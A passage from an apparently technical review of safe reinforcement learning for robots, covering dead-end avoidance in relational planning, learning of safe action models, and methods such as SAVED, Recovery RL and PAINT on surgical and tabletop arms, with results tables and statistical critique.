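| 1.2 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 5.34 | 4.46 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 8.09 | 8.68 |
| Raised from 1.2 to 3.2 in steps | 1 at the end | 8.18 | not tested |
| 3.2, with all knowledge erased at each change | 1 | not tested | 16.6 |

Raising the standard in steps took about as many demonstrations as starting with the highest standard. The teacher can therefore start with a low standard and raise it until the robot performs well enough. When the task changed, letting the robot keep what it had already learned cut the number of demonstrations by about half.

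In the Tireworld and Blocksworld tests, Martínez and colleagues set Vmin just below the best possible value. A teacher would have to guess that value in a new task, which makes Vmin harder to choose. Vmin also sets a minimum for the average result rather than a limit on the risk. A single stack scores about 3.8 if nothing breaks, and a breakage loses 5 points, so a Vmin of 3.2 allows a more than 10% chance that something breaks.

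### General descriptions of past dead ends

The Barcelona methods rely on a teacher and a learned model of what actions do. Ng and Petrick use neither in *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* (2022). After each dead end, their robot stores the state and the action that led there, and doesn't take that action in that state again. It also replaces object names with variables, as the Barcelona rules do. If the car gets stuck between two particular towns, the robot stores something close to "driving from one town to another with no spare in the car and none at the destination".

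Blaming the last action isn't always enough. In one example, the car gets stuck on the short road while driving from the second town to the third. On the next attempt it turns off to a town with a spare, gets a flat and changes the tyre. The only road from there leads back to the third town, where it gets stuck again. The robot therefore goes back to the last point where it had a choice, which is the first turn, and rules out that turn.

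Ng and Petrick averaged their results over ten runs. On the sixth competition problem, the full method found the best policy within a few episodes. When the robot reused its descriptions from the third problem, it found that policy almost immediately.

The obvious alternative, subtracting points for every dead end, can backfire. In a second test, a robot inspected objects and could run out of energy after any move. When getting stranded carried a penalty, the robot sometimes learned to avoid moving and kept docking and undocking at its charging station, because its value estimates spread the penalty from a few bad moves to all moves.

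Storing failures also has limits. The robot has to get stuck before it can learn, and it rules out any action that might lead to a dead end, however small the chance. Ng and Petrick assume that some policy is certain to avoid dead ends. That is true in Tireworld, but where every plan carries some risk, the robot needs a level of acceptable risk, like the Barcelona group's.

With a complete model, a program can find the dead ends without any failures. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) describes a procedure for small training problems that removes every action that might lead to a known dead end, marks every state that no longer has a path to the goal as a dead end, and repeats until nothing changes. In the six-town puzzle, it would first mark having a flat tyre in the middle town as a dead end, then remove the drive to that town.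 The procedure provably finds every state from which no policy is sure to succeed.

*Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) uses a test that needs less computation for the same purpose. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal, and some of these estimates are infinite only when the goal is unreachable. The learner treats a state with an infinite estimate as a dead end and doesn't explore beyond it. The estimate can miss dead ends, so the test reduces the failures but doesn't eliminate them.

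### Permitting only what past runs prove safe

A nano-robot delivering a drug inside a patient may not get a second attempt. Stern and Juba (2017) use this example in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* to argue for robots that don't explore at all. Their robot receives only records of successful runs, for example from a person operating it by hand, and builds the most cautious model that fits those records.

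For each action a, the robot assumes that every fact that was true each time somebody used the action is a precondition:

pre(a) = the intersection of all states s in which a was used

The method builds a model that lists only observed changes as the effects of each action. An ordinary planner then searches this model, and any plan it finds is guaranteed to work in the real world if actions always have the same result.

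In one example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package and takes it to C. After this run, the robot's learned rule allows the drive from A to B only if the package is at B. A second run with the package elsewhere removes this false condition. Until then, the robot cannot solve tasks that require driving from A to B when the package is not there, even though the truck could do them.

Stern and Juba also prove how many runs are enough:

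m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe the state, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. ε is the acceptable chance of finding no plan for a new task of the same kind, and δ is the chance that the recorded runs were unrepresentative. The truck example has 12 actions, two variables and d = 4. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 3,600 runs. This is a worst-case guarantee of how much experience can replace a teacher's answers. In practice, a few well-chosen runs can be enough.

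The 2017 method would not work in Tireworld, where flat tyres happen at random. Worse, a collection of successful runs would include every lucky trip on the short road and leave out every trip where the car got stuck, so the short road would look perfectly safe.

Later work extends the approach to richer models. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), the robot also learns conditions on quantities such as fuel, and it marks an action as unsafe when the robot has too little evidence. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose results depend on the situation, and its algorithm solved the test problems after a few runs.

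*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) limits this caution to irreversible actions. The robot may try a reversible action based on an assumption that could be false, since a mistake only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, measurements must confirm every precondition. The safety proof holds for any planner, including a language model that produces false statements, provided that the list of preconditions is correct and the measurements are reliable.

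### Learned planners and dead ends in 2025 and 2026

Dead ends still cause trouble for programs that learn from earlier successful plans, because those plans contain no examples of what to avoid. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) tested guidance learned from a handful of solved problems. The guidance led to failures on only one kind of task, which was also the only kind with dead ends.

Learning from failed attempts can make this worse. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025), the learner treats whatever an attempt achieved as if it had been the goal, a common way to learn from failures. The best version solved 82.4% of the test problems. But in a task about making sandwiches for children, some of whom need gluten-free ingredients, the learner could run out of them and still count the attempt as a success because it had fed some of the children. It therefore had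 no data on how to avoid the dead end.

Dead ends also leave gaps in the learned model. In the puzzle *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes, and a box in a corner can't be moved out. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), eight of ten attempts to learn the puzzle's rules from incomplete descriptions of the actions went wrong because boxes stuck in corners kept the learner from reaching whole regions of the puzzle.

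Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, study a choice much like the one in Tireworld, but with a planner that works from camera images. In their example, a direct path across ice takes 10 steps, and the robot falls through half the time. A fall uses up the whole 50-step episode, so the expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, and a 20-step detour is better. If the detour took more than 30 steps, the robot would cross the ice under the same rule.

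The planner, called CoLaP, simulates eight possible futures for each plan and estimates how long each will take to reach the goal. The estimated time between two states can differ by direction. Falling through the ice takes one step, but no recorded run climbs back out, so the learned time for the way back grows very large. The planner thus learns which outcomes are irreversible without labelled failures, though the recordings must include falls. On four tasks with irreversible hazards, planning with this estimate succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 61.1% for an estimate that had to be the same in both directions.

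Across nine simulated tasks, CoLaP succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the planner it builds on. Nearly all of the gain came from navigation and reaching. On the three tasks that involved moving objects, CoLaP did worse than simpler learned policies, and it almost never carried a cube past a hole in a table. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the planner fails at these tasks even without the hazard, partly because its representation of the scene hardly changes when the cube moves.

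## The method tested on pegs that roll away and tableware that breaks

The Barcelona group also tried dead-end avoidance on two object-handling tasks. It tested the 2014 version on an assembly task, mostly in simulation, and the 2015 version on a real arm that clears a table.

### A peg that lies on its side

The assembly task is the Cranfield benchmark, a standard test in robotics. In *Teaching a Robot the Semantics of Assembly Tasks*, Savarimuthu, Buch and colleagues divide it into nine steps. The robot first puts three round pegs and two square ones into the back plate, in any order. One of the round pegs is a shaft that holds a pendulum. The robot adds the pendulum after this shaft, then attaches the pendulum's screw-on head. The separator goes on after the square pegs, and the front plate goes on last.

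Martínez and colleagues had a simulated robot assemble the piece in ten episodes with every peg standing upright. From the eleventh episode on, one peg lay flat. The robot can try to place a flat peg directly, which sometimes works, but if the grip is poor the peg may fall and roll away. The safe alternative is to stand the peg up first. The robot didn't need that action in the first ten episodes, so a teacher has to demonstrate it.

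In another of the group's simulations, a peg lying flat never went into its hole, so the robot soon ran out of plans, asked for help and learned to stand the peg up, even without dead-end avoidance. When inserting a flat peg directly sometimes works, REX-D has less reason to ask, but a robot with dead-end avoidance asks about flat pegs once it has lost one.

Across 500 simulated runs, the robot with dead-end avoidance reached a success rate above 90% within 11 episodes after the change. It needed an average of 0.9 more demonstrations than REX-D alone. One demonstration is enough to teach the missing action. The average difference is probably below one because some robots using REX-D alone fail with flat pegs so often that they run out of plans and also ask for a demonstration.

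This adds little to the teaching the assembly already requires. In simulations by Savarimuthu and colleagues, REX-D needed about 9 demonstrations and 37 actions to learn the task when every action worked, and about 13 demonstrations and 95 actions when actions succeeded only 40% of the time. Unreliable actions therefore took more of the teacher's time than avoiding dead ends did.

Standing the peg up may reduce the risk without removing it. In a sample rule from the same work, an upright peg goes into the hole 60% of the time and ends up where the robot can't grasp it 20% of the time, and the noise effect covers the rest. A robot with that rule would have to ask about upright pegs too. If the teacher said yes, the 2015 version would also let the robot place a flat peg without asking, as long as the robot estimated the risk at about 20% or less.

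### What happened on the real robot

Martínez and colleagues also ran the assembly on a real robot called MARVIN, which has two arms and three sets of cameras. They did no systematic trials on it and have no meaningful statistics.

Savarimuthu and colleagues later reported that MARVIN completed the assembly, apart from the screwing step, in about half of its attempts. If the eight remaining steps were equally reliable, each would have worked about 92% of the time. The robot failed most often when placing the pendulum, because there was very little space between the peg and the separator. Dead-end avoidance does little to prevent such failures, since the robot had the right plan but lacked the precision to carry it out.

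The cameras also had trouble locating single pegs, so the team put the pegs in a magazine, a holder whose shape was easier to recognise. The holder kept the pegs from lying loose on the table, which was the situation Martínez and colleagues had simulated.

If the cameras miss a part at the start, the planner may also fail to find a plan. A teacher who mistook this for a dead end would teach the robot to act cautiously around actions that had caused no harm.

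Demonstrating an action also takes more work on a real robot than in a simulator, where a program supplies the right action. To teach MARVIN a new movement, a person moves a part containing a magnetic sensor. The robot holds an identical part, copies the movement and records the forces. It then practises, usually four to six times, until it is nearly as fast as the person.

### Clearing a table with a real arm

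For the table-clearing test, the group used a robot arm with a gripper, and a depth camera mounted on the ceiling. Two plates, two cups and a spoon stood on the table. The robot could put any item on another, put it back on the table, or take all the stacks to the kitchen. A plate may fall off a cup or a spoon, and a cup may fall off a spoon. The tableware was plastic, and the group counted an object as broken if it fell from a considerable height. The teacher answered questions at a computer near the robot.

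The group trained one model with dead-end avoidance and one with REX-D alone, for eight episodes each and with an exploration threshold of 3. The robot then cleared the table 15 times with each model:

| Result | With dead-end avoidance | REX-D alone |
|---|---|---|
| One pile, nothing broken | 10 runs | 9 runs |
| Two piles, nothing broken | 3 runs | 0 runs |
| At least one object broken | 2 runs | 6 runs |
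| Average score of the successful one-pile runs | 3.78 | 3.58 |

Dead-end avoidance reduced the share of runs with a broken object from 40% to 13%. The group's results table doesn't include the number of questions or demonstrations, so it's unclear how much work the teacher had to do.

The scores follow the rules of the plate-and-cup example. Stacking five objects into one pile takes four moves, so a perfect run scores 5 − 4 × 0.05 − 1 = 3.80. The model with dead-end avoidance came within half a move of this on average. The model without it wasted about four moves per run, even when nothing broke. It had apparently learned the task less well, either because it received less help or because its training went badly by chance.

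### When two piles are better than one

The model with dead-end avoidance stopped at two piles in 20% of its runs because, according to the group, joining them was not worth the risk of breaking something. The rewards show how much risk would have been worth taking.

Two piles need only three stacking moves but cost an extra point to carry, so they score 5 − 3 × 0.05 − 2 = 2.85. Joining them gains 3.80 − 2.85 = 0.95 points. A broken object costs 5 points. If r is the probability of a breakage, joining the piles is worthwhile only if

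5r < 0.95, or r < 19%.

If a breakage also loses the robot the 5 points for clearing the table, the total loss is 10 points and the limit falls to 9.5%. Stopping at two piles can therefore be the best choice, even though the result is less tidy.

After so little training, the robot can easily overestimate the risk. One fall in five attempts gives an estimate of 20%, just enough to make the robot keep the piles apart. A sixth attempt without a fall would lower the estimate to 17%, and the robot would join the piles. With the stricter limit of 9.5%, it would need eleven attempts with only one fall, but the safety method limits such attempts.

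There may also have been a safer way to make one pile. If a spoon was in the way, for instance, the robot would have lost only 0.10 points by taking it off and putting it back on top later. It could then have put the cups on the plates first and saved a point on carrying. Judging by the average scores, the three runs with two piles earned about 2.74 points each, roughly two moves' worth of points below the best two-pile score, so the robot had probably done some rearranging before it stopped.

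The REX-D model never finished with two unbroken piles. If its rules had included a risk as high as 40%, its planner should have left the piles apart, because joining them would lose 2 points on average to gain 0.95. The rules probably understated the risk after a few lucky placements in training.

Subtracting 5 points for each run with a breakage, and assuming that these runs otherwise scored like the successful ones, gives rough averages of 2.9 points for the model with dead-end avoidance and 1.6 for REX-D. A robot that always made two piles and never broke anything would score 2.85, so most of the gain over REX-D could have come from settling for two piles.

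### Two breakages against six

Fifteen runs per model are too few to rule out chance. If both models were equally safe, a difference at least this unusual would arise about 21% of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher test. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at about 2% to 40% for the model with dead-end avoidance and 16% to 68% for REX-D. If the true rates were 13% and 40%, an experiment would need about 40 to 50 runs per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

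The group also trained each method only once, a problem that more runs with the same two models would not solve. What a robot learns depends on which accidents happen during training. In the driving puzzle, some REX-D robots found the safe road and others never did. A second REX-D robot might have dropped a plate early and learned to be careful, while a second robot with dead-end avoidance might have missed the accident it needed to learn from. Separating the effect of the method from luck would require several training runs per method.

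The simulated assembly test provides stronger statistical evidence because the group repeated it 500 times, but the simulator includes only the failures that somebody programmed into it. The table-clearing test includes real slips and camera errors. Both results favor the method, which makes it more likely that the method helps, but the size of the benefit on a real robot remains uncertain.

### Why objects still broke

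Something broke in 13% of the runs on the real arm, although the abstract of *Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning* guarantees safety. The group attributes this to the robot's imperfect actions and perception, and says it would be very hard to reduce breakages further without improving the actions.

Even rare slips can add up to this rate. If each of the four placements in a run has a 3.5% chance of an accident, something breaks in about 13% of runs. Such a slip may well not appear in training, because ten attempts have a 70% chance (0.965¹⁰) of passing without one. The safety check would then fail to detect the risk.

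A description made of simple facts also leaves out important differences. "The cup is on the plate" is true whether the cup is in the centre or near the edge. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *New System Brings Human-Like Planning to Robots* describes SPOT, a newer system for tasks such as stacking dishes. SPOT plans from 3D data about the objects' shapes and positions, so nobody has to describe the scene in symbols first.

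### Better actions and mistakes that the robot can undo

In a follow-up paper, *Relational Reinforcement Learning for Planning with Exogenous Effects*, Martínez, Alenyà and colleagues (2017) improved the arm's actions before training began, because they had found that when actions failed often, the robot needed many more attempts to learn a usable model. The robot now used V-MIN, and its new task was to pile up used tableware that people kept bringing to a restaurant table. Mobile robots were supposed to collect the piles, but a person played their part.

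The robot had five training sessions of 30 steps each and kept what it had learned from one to the next. It started with only plates and cups, and cutlery appeared from the second session on. The last column shows how far its score fell short of the best possible one:

| Session | Objects | Requests to the teacher | Points below the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium, first | 13 | 6 | 26 |
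| Medium, second | 13 | 3 | 17 |
| Difficult, first | 18 | 4 | 51 |
| Difficult, second | 18 | 1 | 29 |

The teacher answered 21 requests in 150 steps, and the robot needed less help each time it repeated a level. The robot learned no new action from some requests. Twice in the first two sessions, the best answer was to do nothing because a mobile robot was about to collect the pile. Another time, the robot asked for help even though it already had a good plan, because the teacher had set Vmin too high. The teacher then corrected the value.

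In this version, a bad pile was unstable, but the tableware did not break. In the second session, the robot put a plate on a pile that contained a cup and cutlery, and the mobile robot left the unstable pile behind. The robot asked for help, and the teacher took the plate off. The robot then put the plate back as an exploratory action, which made the pile unstable again, and removed the plate itself. Repeating the mistake took two steps, but it let the robot practice correcting the problem, which would have been impossible if the plate had fallen and broken.

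## A surgical robot arm that stays near what worked before

The Barcelona robot could check its plans for danger because people had described its world as a set of facts, such as "the cup is on the plate", and named actions. An arm that winds a thread around a surgical instrument has no such description. It makes twenty or more small movements, none exactly like an earlier one, and a difference of a few millimetres may make a movement harmful. The robot therefore has to estimate danger from measured positions or camera images. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes some methods that learn this estimate from the robot's past successes and others that learn it from past failures.

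### Planning a route back to familiar ground

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, used past successes to train a da Vinci Research Kit, the research version of a surgical robot. The cables that drive its arms make them imprecise, so the robot has to learn from real movements how they respond to commands. The arms are also expensive and delicate, so it can't learn by moving at random.

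The robot starts with demonstrations that reach the goal safely but slowly. It stores every state from these runs, and later from its own successful runs, in a safe set. Since it never returns to exactly the same position, it treats any state within a distance α of a stored one as safe too. Before each movement, it then plans as follows:

1. It generates many possible sequences of H movements. On the real robot, H was 10.
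2. It simulates each sequence several times with a learned model of how the arm moves. The model consists of five neural networks, and their disagreement shows where the robot has too little experience.
3. It discards a sequence if any simulation ends outside the safe region, or if more than a share 1 − β of the simulations break a constraint, such as "don't touch the obstacle".
4. From the remaining sequences, it picks the one that should reach the goal soonest.
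5. It performs only the first movement and plans again.

In symbols, the robot looks for the movements u that minimise

E[Σ C(xₜ₊ᵢ, uₜ₊ᵢ) + V(xₜ₊H)]

where the sum runs over the H planned steps. C is 1 for every step outside the goal and 0 inside it, and V is a learned estimate of how many steps remain after the plan ends.

The robot needs a rule about where its plans must end because it looks only a few steps ahead. A racing car that plans over a short distance may enter a bend too fast to get round it. If every plan has to end near a state from which the robot has finished the task before, the robot is less likely to get into a position it can't recover from. It may still leave this safe region partway through a plan, which is how it finds shortcuts, and each successful shortcut enlarges the region. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's robot, which has to be able to get home, this one only has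 to be able to get back to some point on a route that worked.

The rule relies on nearby states being alike, but a position just beside a stored one may lie on the other side of an edge, which the distance α doesn't reflect.

### A figure of eight and a surgical knot

In both tests on the real robot, the arm had to speed up a movement while staying within 1 cm of a reference path. Thananjeyan and colleagues programmed 100 demonstrations per task by hand and made them slightly irregular. In a simulated navigation task, 20 demonstrations were enough, though learning was less steady.

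| | Figure of eight | Surgical knot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simulations that could leave the tube | 20% | 35% |
| Success rate during training | over 80% | over 75% in 50 attempts |
| Steps in the demonstrations | 40 | 34 |
| Steps after training | 26 and 32 (two halves) | 22 |

The two comparison methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. On the figure of eight, both left the tube in nearly every attempt. On the knot, the method that learned without a model almost always left the tube. The other method, which planned with the same kind of model but without the safe region or the estimate of remaining steps, rarely left the tube but almost never tied the knot.

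Thananjeyan and colleagues describe SAVED's own violations as occasional but don't give a count. They counted an attempt as a success only if the arm stayed inside the tube throughout, so the arm must have left the tube in fewer than a quarter of its attempts at the knot. Training took about an hour. Afterwards the robot tied the knot 20 times out of 20, though its true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

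The robot learned only the part of the knot in which one arm winds the thread, while the other arm followed a fixed program. The figure of eight also had to be split into two halves, because the robot would otherwise have taken a shortcut where the path crosses itself. Leaving the tube did no damage, since the arm could move back. The experiments show that a robot can learn quickly within tight limits, but they don't test it near anything irreversible.

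A proof also shows that the expected number of steps never rises from one attempt to the next. It assumes that the robot knows exactly how its arm responds, apart from limited disturbances, and can always stay within the safe set. A robot that is still learning its own model meets these conditions only approximately.

### Recovery RL: a second policy takes over

A robot that stays near its past successes treats most unfamiliar states as possibly unsafe. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach, letting the robot go anywhere unless its situation resembles one that led to an earlier failure.

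The method uses two policies. The task policy tries only to do the job, and the recovery policy tries only to stay out of trouble. A neural network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action and so determines which policy is in control:

1. Before training, people record examples of failures. For the da Vinci robot, they steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle, which gave 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them with a violation.
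2. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from these recordings.
3. During training, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
4. If the risk is at or below a threshold ε, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.
5. All three components continue to learn from what happens.

The risk estimate is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ · E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

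where c is 1 if the state is a violation, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant violations count for less. If a collision is k steps away and has probability p, the formula gives p · γᵏ.

On the real robot, γ was 0.55 and ε was 0.05. The table shows the estimate for an arm heading towards an obstacle:

| Steps until the collision | Collision certain | Collision 50% likely |
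|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.0503 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.275 |

The recovery policy takes control five steps before a collision that is certain, but only three steps before one that is 50% likely. One step before a possible collision, it takes control if the probability is above 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The threshold of 0.05 combines how likely an accident is with how soon it would happen, so it doesn't mean a 5% chance of an accident, and a person can't set it as directly as the acceptable risk in the Barcelona method.

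When the recovery policy steps in, the robot records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy then learns that dangerous actions don't get it closer to the goal. Without this relabelling, the task policy keeps proposing the same actions, and the robot rarely succeeded in a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others.

### Three times as many successes per violation

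On the da Vinci robot, the arm had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained each method three times and scored it by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method, which trained a single policy to do the task and avoid collisions. In a second test, where the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone, Recovery RL was again safer and more successful. Across six simulated tasks, its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

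A ratio doesn't show how many accidents happened. A robot with 30 successes and 9 violations scores 3.1, the same as one with 300 successes and 96 violations. For an arm that breaks easily, the difference between 9 and 96 violations matters more than the ratio.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when a violation occurred. In the simulated block task, the recovery policy was already active in 95 to 98% of cases, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. They suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor in such cases. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the collisions, so the critic had missed the danger each time and its estimate would not have triggered a call for help.

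### Placing the boundary where dead ends begin

The risk estimate in Recovery RL depends on how the robot currently behaves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, illustrate this with a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous, and avoids them, so never improves. If an expert beside the driver could always bring the car back, the same roads would be safe to practise on.

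Their method therefore estimates how risky a state would be if the best possible recovery policy took over from there. In their example, a car is approaching an obstacle at a given speed, and within a certain distance even full braking can't prevent a crash. States closer than that are dead ends, and the robot should be free to explore all others.

If nothing happens by chance, a single threshold can separate the two groups exactly. Let V be the risk of a state under the best recovery policy, and let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between entering a dead end and the failure itself. Then:

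- V = 0 in a safe state, because some sequence of actions avoids failure forever.
- V ≥ γᴴ⁻¹ in a dead end, because failure comes within H steps whatever the robot does.

An action that leads to a dead end has a risk of γ · V, which is at least γᴴ, while a safe action has a risk of 0. The robot can therefore set the threshold to γᴴ and allow only actions whose risk is below it, which blocks all the dangerous actions and none of the safe ones. With γ = 0.9 and H = 4, the threshold is 0.66.

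This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. An action that leads to a dead end one time in ten has a risk below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.66 allows it. In the driving puzzle, the rule would permit the short road, which has a 35% chance of stranding the car. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a small threshold in practice, but a small threshold no longer marks exactly where dead ends begin.

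Their definition of a dead end is also narrower than the usual one in planning, because a state counts only if a failure follows it. A robot whose peg has rolled out of reach can wait indefinitely without violating any constraint, so the method would detect the lost peg as a dead end only if somebody had labelled it as a failure.

The group tested the method on five simulated navigation tasks in which any contact with a forbidden area ended the attempt. Each cell shows the average score after training, followed by the number of violations during training:

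| Task | No safety layer | Recovery RL | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, simpler course | 17.4 / 3,330 | 7.5 / 92 | 20.8 / 86 |
| Point robot, harder course | 12.6 / 12,375 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
| Car | 16.7 / 14,850 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 17.0 / 31,450 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

On the fifth and easiest task, all three scored about the same. Moving the boundary clearly helped the point robot and the car but didn't improve the four-legged robot's score. The trained car still violated a constraint in 9.1% of its test runs, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

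The violation counts exclude accidents in the data used to train both safety methods beforehand. This data came from two million recorded steps, half from random actions and half from training a robot with no safety layer. Such accidents do no harm in simulation, but a real robot would have to go through them or somebody would have to stage them.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough

If the threshold is too low, the recovery policy is nearly always in control and the robot stops doing its job. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case when they added Recovery RL's safety layer to a four-legged robot that had already learned to reach its goals. The recovery policy took over in 98.7% of steps. The robot had no violations in 500 test runs, but its score fell from 17.0 to 0.8. If the threshold is too high, the recovery policy takes over too late to help, or not at all.

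SAVED has the same problem with its distance α. In a simulated navigation task, when α was too small, the robot hardly explored, so its model stayed poor and it made no progress. When α was too large, the robot wandered into unsafe areas early in training. Lowering β, the required probability of obeying the constraints, led to many more collisions, and at β = 0 most attempts ended in a collision or another failure.

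Even a well-placed threshold can make the robot switch back and forth when the risk hovers around it. Ak, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation*, avoid this with two thresholds. Their robot stirs particles in a bowl and has separate skills to prevent spilling, sliding the bowl and tipping it over. A skill takes over when a measurement rises above the upper threshold and returns control only when the measurement falls below the lower one. Unlike the other methods here, this one uses hand-written rules to judge the risk, though the robot learns the preventive skills itself.

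### No one to ask

Like the Barcelona method, Recovery RL looks for a safe alternative to a risky action, but its recovery policy always produces some action, and the robot performs it without checking whether the action's risk is below the threshold. If every available action is dangerous, the robot performs one of them anyway. People help only before training, by recording demonstrations or staging failures.

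The robot could also compare the recovery action's estimated risk with the threshold, and stop to ask for help if it is too high. This would cover cases where the critic detects the danger but the recovery policy can't prevent it. It would not have helped with the collisions on the da Vinci robot, because the critic didn't detect the danger. In such cases the robot would need another trigger to ask for help, such as a sign that the current state is unfamiliar, or a classifier trained on people's labels to recognize states the robot can't undo.

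### Results from 2026

Newer work has partly eased the trade-off between safety and learning, at least for short tabletop tasks. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) extended Recovery RL in *Failure-Aware RL* and tested the extended method on a real Franka arm. The arm had to push a fragile object around a wall, push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds.

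Their robot begins with policies trained on demonstrations, so it makes fewer random movements. It judges an action by simulating the next few steps with a learned model and adding up the predicted failures. When Li and colleagues replaced this model with Recovery RL's critic in simulation, the number of attempts with a failure rose by 14 to 92%, depending on the task.

Over 50 training attempts per task on the real arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% compared with the same learner without a safety layer. A person first spent 30 to 60 minutes per task operating the arm by remote control to record normal runs, rescues and deliberate failures. That recording time is reasonable if each failure means replacing a broken object, but if a failure only means picking up a stray ball, recording may take longer than picking up the ball a few dozen times.

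The safety layer's effect on performance is less clear. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.3%, which matches their robot's gain over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, the learner without a safety layer improved by 15%, though from lower starting scores. The safer robot finished ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the third, but the scores varied so much that these differences may be due to chance. The safety layer didn't noticeably harm learning.

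A competing group got a less favourable result when it tested the method on a different arm. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, had a person supervise five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, and take over when necessary:

| Method | Steps under human control during training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision only | 34.3% | 81% |
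| With Li and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 77% |
| With UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |

With only 20 test runs per task, the difference between 81% and 77% could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human control is larger, but it also depends on how patient the person was, since they decided when to take over.

Deng and colleagues argue that supervisors spend most of their time on robots that are stuck but not in danger. A gripper may press a memory module against the edge of its slot for a long time without breaking anything, so a risk estimate would not detect the problem. UniIntervene instead tracks estimated progress towards the goal. If progress stalls over several steps, it looks up a similar situation in which a person stepped in and steers the arm towards a good state that followed.

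Like SAVED, this makes the robot return to something that worked before, but only after it gets stuck. The robot needs a suitable example in its memory, and Deng and colleagues still leave rare and unsafe failures to a person. *Recova* (2026) also involves people, using their demonstrations to update the robot's policy after deployment. Its evaluation counts human interventions as well as completed tasks and successful recoveries, which makes it harder for a method to appear safe merely because the operator handles the difficult cases.

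## A simulated arm that learns which states it cannot undo

A safety critic like the one in Recovery RL estimates how close a robot is to an accident. After an accident, the robot may keep practising with nothing in reach until somebody notices. In 2022, Xie and colleagues developed PAINT (proactive agent interventions), a method for robots to learn to recognise when they are stuck and call a person. They tested it only in simulation and left real robots to future work.

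In the two arm tasks, the robot practises without regular resets by learning two policies, a method from an earlier algorithm called MEDAL. The forward policy attempts the task, such as moving a mug to a marked spot. The backward policy returns the scene to a state similar to those in a set of demonstrations, so that the forward policy can try again. The policies alternate every 300 steps, where each step is one small movement. The robot can keep practising this way until it drops the mug where it can't pick it up.

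### Finding the accident with 14 labels

When the robot asks for help, the person resets the scene and labels states from the run that just ended as reversible or irreversible. Xie and colleagues assume that a robot that gets stuck stays stuck, so every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible. The person therefore only needs to find that first state, even in a run of 10,000 steps or more.

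A binary search does this quickly. The person first labels the state in the middle of the run. If it is reversible, the accident happened later, so the search continues in the second half. Otherwise, it continues in the first half. Each label halves the remaining stretch, so a run of 10,000 steps takes 14 labels (2¹⁴ = 16,384) and a run of 100,000 steps takes 17.

The assumption nearly follows from the definition of an irreversible state. If the robot could escape from a later state, it could have escaped from the earlier one by passing through the later one. The assumption fails if something other than the robot changes the scene, such as a passer-by pushing the mug back.

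A wrong answer is a more likely problem. Suppose the robot loses the mug at step 2,000 and the person mistakenly calls step 5,000 reversible. The search then looks only at later steps, and the robot learns from 3,000 wrong labels. Xie and colleagues simulated such mistakes in a maze by making labels in certain areas wrong 20% of the time. To compensate, they asked about ten neighbouring states and took the majority answer, which took ten times as many labels. The robot then succeeded 60% of the time when the errors made irreversible states look reversible, and 80% when they did the opposite.

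### A penalty for getting stuck

The labels train a classifier, a small neural network that estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether a state is reversible. The robot uses it to change the rewards it learns from:

- If an action leads to a reversible state, the robot receives the normal reward r(s, a).
- If it leads to an irreversible state, the robot receives R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is a margin.

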